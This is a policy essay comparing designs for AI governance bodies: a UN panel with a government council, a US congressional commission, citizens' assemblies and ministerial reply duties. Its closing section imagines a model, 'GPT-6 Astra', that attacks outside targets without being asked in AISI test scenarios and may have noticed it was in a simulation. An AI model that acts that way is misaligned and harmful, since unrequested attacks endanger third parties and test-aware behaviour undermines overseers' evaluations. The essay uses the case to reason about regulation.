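The UN could have given its scientific panel a political board as well. While governments were still negotiating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested a council of 40 governments alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts. Current employees of governments or companies could not serve as experts, but former employees could.

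The secretary-general would propose the experts and the council would approve them. The experts would write an annual report that included every credible position on each disputed question. Any government on the council could add a footnote saying it disagreed, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. Ten governments that disliked a sentence could usually get it deleted at the IPCC, but under this plan they could only add footnotes.

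The plan has two weaknesses. First, the council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds vote, so any 14 governments could threaten to block it to bargain over sentences they didn't have the votes to change. Second, 27 governments could overrule the experts even on a matter of fact, whereas IPCC authors can reject a change that contradicts the evidence. Both problems would shrink if the experts could publish their own text whatever the council decided. Morse and colleagues partly provide for this, since their four working groups would release drafts twice a year before the council voted on anything.

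The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has another way to limit vetoes. Its former chief of staff explains in IPS Journal that governments use "consensus minus one" to approve reports on how well each country fights bribery. A country therefore can't block criticism of itself unless at least one other country joins it. Under that rule, the United States alone couldn't delete a sentence about an American company's model.

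She also asks who would represent each government. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members do roughly the same job at home. AI has no such group of officials, so a council of 40 might include both a cybersecurity chief and a trade diplomat.

In the end, the UN created no council. Instead, the panel gathers evidence and the Global Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers, as Finlay (2026) describes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.

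### Legislators, companies and experts on one commission

Zoë Baird, who advised the US commerce secretary on technology, wants Congress to appoint a single commission of its own committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of AI companies and public interest groups (Baird, 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*). Its first report, due within six months, would cover what the government should do, what companies should be responsible for, how to share information about risks, and which agreements to seek abroad, including with China. The commission would only advise, but the committee leaders on it could turn its advice into a bill. Baird doesn't include serving civil servants, which seems a mistake because the commission would have to assess what the government is capable of.

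Baird's main precedent, the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, supports her less than she suggests. A private task force at the Markle Foundation, which she ran, did the work that took six months. By her own account, the official 9/11 Commission took another 20 months to absorb it. Congress had also barred serving legislators and officials from that commission.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a better precedent. Congress created it in 2018 to work out how the country should defend itself against cyberattacks. Its members included four serving legislators, along with executive officials and outside experts. The commission made about 80 recommendations in March 2020, and Congress had written about 25 of them into law by January 2021. One of these created the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later reportedly asked AI companies not to share their models with AISI.

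A supporter of a scientists-only commission would worry that members of a body that includes non-scientists would bargain over the facts. For example, a company might accept outside audits if the report called a danger "possible" instead of "likely". Baird could avoid this by having the independent experts publish their findings first, in a document the other members couldn't edit. The members could then bargain over how to respond to the findings.

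### Citizens chosen by lot

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would go much further. In her book *Politics Without Politicians*, she argues that randomly chosen citizens should replace elected politicians. She shares the scientists-only side's dislike of politicians, but would hand their power to citizens instead of scientists. In *Can We Save Democracy?*, a critic in The Nation objects that her plan would rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it", and voters would be unable to remove the people in charge because they never elected them.

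Her proposal for AI, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, is more modest. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and governments are in a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the others get nothing. Similarly, a country may race ahead on AI only because it doesn't trust its rival to hold back.

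The table gives one country's payoffs, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6 | 6 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 6, so it should hold back if *q* is above 60%. Inspections that raised *q* from 50% to 70% would therefore change its decision from racing to holding back, without anyone forcing it.

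But suppose racing while the rival holds back is worth 12, because a lead in AI brings military power. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so trust doesn't help. The countries would need penalties large enough to deter cheating. Landemore and Tang assume a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead, but some people in Washington and Beijing presumably disagree.

Even in a stag hunt, where each side would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same, an assembly of ordinary people couldn't tell whether a laboratory was secretly training a model. Technically skilled inspectors would have to do that. Landemore and Tang reply that inspectors hired by the companies to apply limits the companies chose won't reassure a rival government. An assembly could at least choose the limits.

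In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a process that starts with a chatbot survey, which could reach hundreds of millions of people within months. Live online discussions would follow, then local and national assemblies that fed into a global one. The result would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court would enforce it. The survey stage has a conflict of interest, since AI companies' own models would summarise what people think about restraining those companies. Landemore accepts that this is a problem and cites an investigation which found that some models have more secular or individualist values than any society surveyed.

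### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

Ireland has the best record. Its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens chosen at random, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the near-total ban on abortion, which voters approved in 2018. In both cases experts gave evidence, citizens made a recommendation and the whole electorate decided.

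France had less success. In 2020 the 150 members of its Citizens' Convention on Climate made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but he immediately rejected three and the government weakened others. The members gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals.

The closest example to AI risk comes from Taiwan. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. According to Tang, 447 people then discussed the problem online, at tables of about ten. That summer the legislature passed a law that made platforms check who was paying for advertisements. Tang was the minister in charge for most of this period and so is not a neutral judge of the process.

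Tang also explains that an idea went forward only if everyone at a table could live with it, so the most drastic proposals never did. Suppose half the population could accept a ban, and nobody persuades anyone. The chance that ten random people could all accept it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and the chance that it would get through at even one of 44 tables is about 4%. A proposal that 90% of people could accept would almost certainly get through somewhere. The rule suits a problem like advertising fraud, where almost everyone wants roughly the same thing, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to ban a dangerous model if half the public opposed the ban.

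There is much less evidence about global assemblies. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that one was being set up, but its first subject was climate change.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower plan that a single country could try. A hundred Americans chosen at random would spend three months learning about AI. They would then select three "constitutions", documents that tell a model how to behave, from a list submitted by laboratories, researchers and the public. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would check the candidates beforehand and study how models trained on them behaved. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three. The citizens would choose the values and the scientists would test the results. However, CAISI would also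 help write the citizens' briefing, which a government could use to try to steer them towards the answer it wanted.

### Making governments answer

Most of these designs would work better if scientists controlled the published findings and the report printed any member's dissent. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. A government that edited the scientists' findings would therefore probably lose some of the benefit of consulting them. Dissents let readers see whether a vague sentence reflects real uncertainty or a compromise.

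Neither safeguard makes a government act, but a law can at least require it to reply. Britain's Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. Ministers then propose a limit, which Parliament votes on, and they must publish their reasons if they depart from the advice. They must also respond to the committee's annual progress report by 15 October. Governments set the first six limits at the recommended level, although the committee often complained that their policies weren't enough to meet them.

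Governments can also miss a deadline for replying. The Irish government promised to answer each of the Convention's reports in parliament within four months, but was late with several. For AI, four months would often be too long. A law could set a 30-day deadline and restrict the model until the minister replied. Delay would then cost the company money, which would give it a reason to press for an answer.

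### GPT-6 Astra under two designs

Suppose first that Britain adopted the 1983 approach with a 30-day deadline. AISI would publish its findings on the attacks Astra made without being asked, including how much adding one sentence to its instructions reduced them. A researcher who thought the model had noticed it was in a simulation could add a dissent. The minister would then hear from OpenAI about its filters and from companies that run power stations or hospitals about how an attack would affect them. She might allow the model on condition that customers include the extra sentence, and would have to explain in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable.

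This would be fairly quick, and voters would know whom to blame. But the minister would be deciding after the product was finished, while its maker and perhaps the American government lobbied her to approve it. She could also say very little in her written reply.

Now suppose a citizens' assembly had met a year earlier to set limits. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes this as a suitable task for an assembly, because officials can then act quickly in an emergency within limits the public has already accepted. After hearing from experts who disagreed, the members might have decided that no model should attack outside targets in more than 10% of runs on AISI's hardest scenarios. Parliament would have put this limit into law. Scientists would then have tested Astra and officials would have applied the rule, without anyone having to decide under pressure whether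 the rate was too high.

The scientists would still have had a lot of influence over the result. In AISI's ten most troublesome scenarios, Astra fails the test with a rate of 52% without the extra sentence but seems to pass with a rate of 8% when it is included, and the citizens probably wouldn't have known that the wording mattered. The 8% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 49 runs and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Astra would therefore fail if the law required OpenAI to show that the rate was below 10%, but pass if the law required the regulator to show that it was above 10%. The assembly would have needed to decide who had the burden of proof, which is a choice between two kinds of mistake and doesn't require knowing machine learning.

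The assembly might also have set no limit on this behaviour. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, so a year earlier the members would have had little reason to ask about it. A minister would then have had to decide after all, with 30 days to answer the scientists' report.
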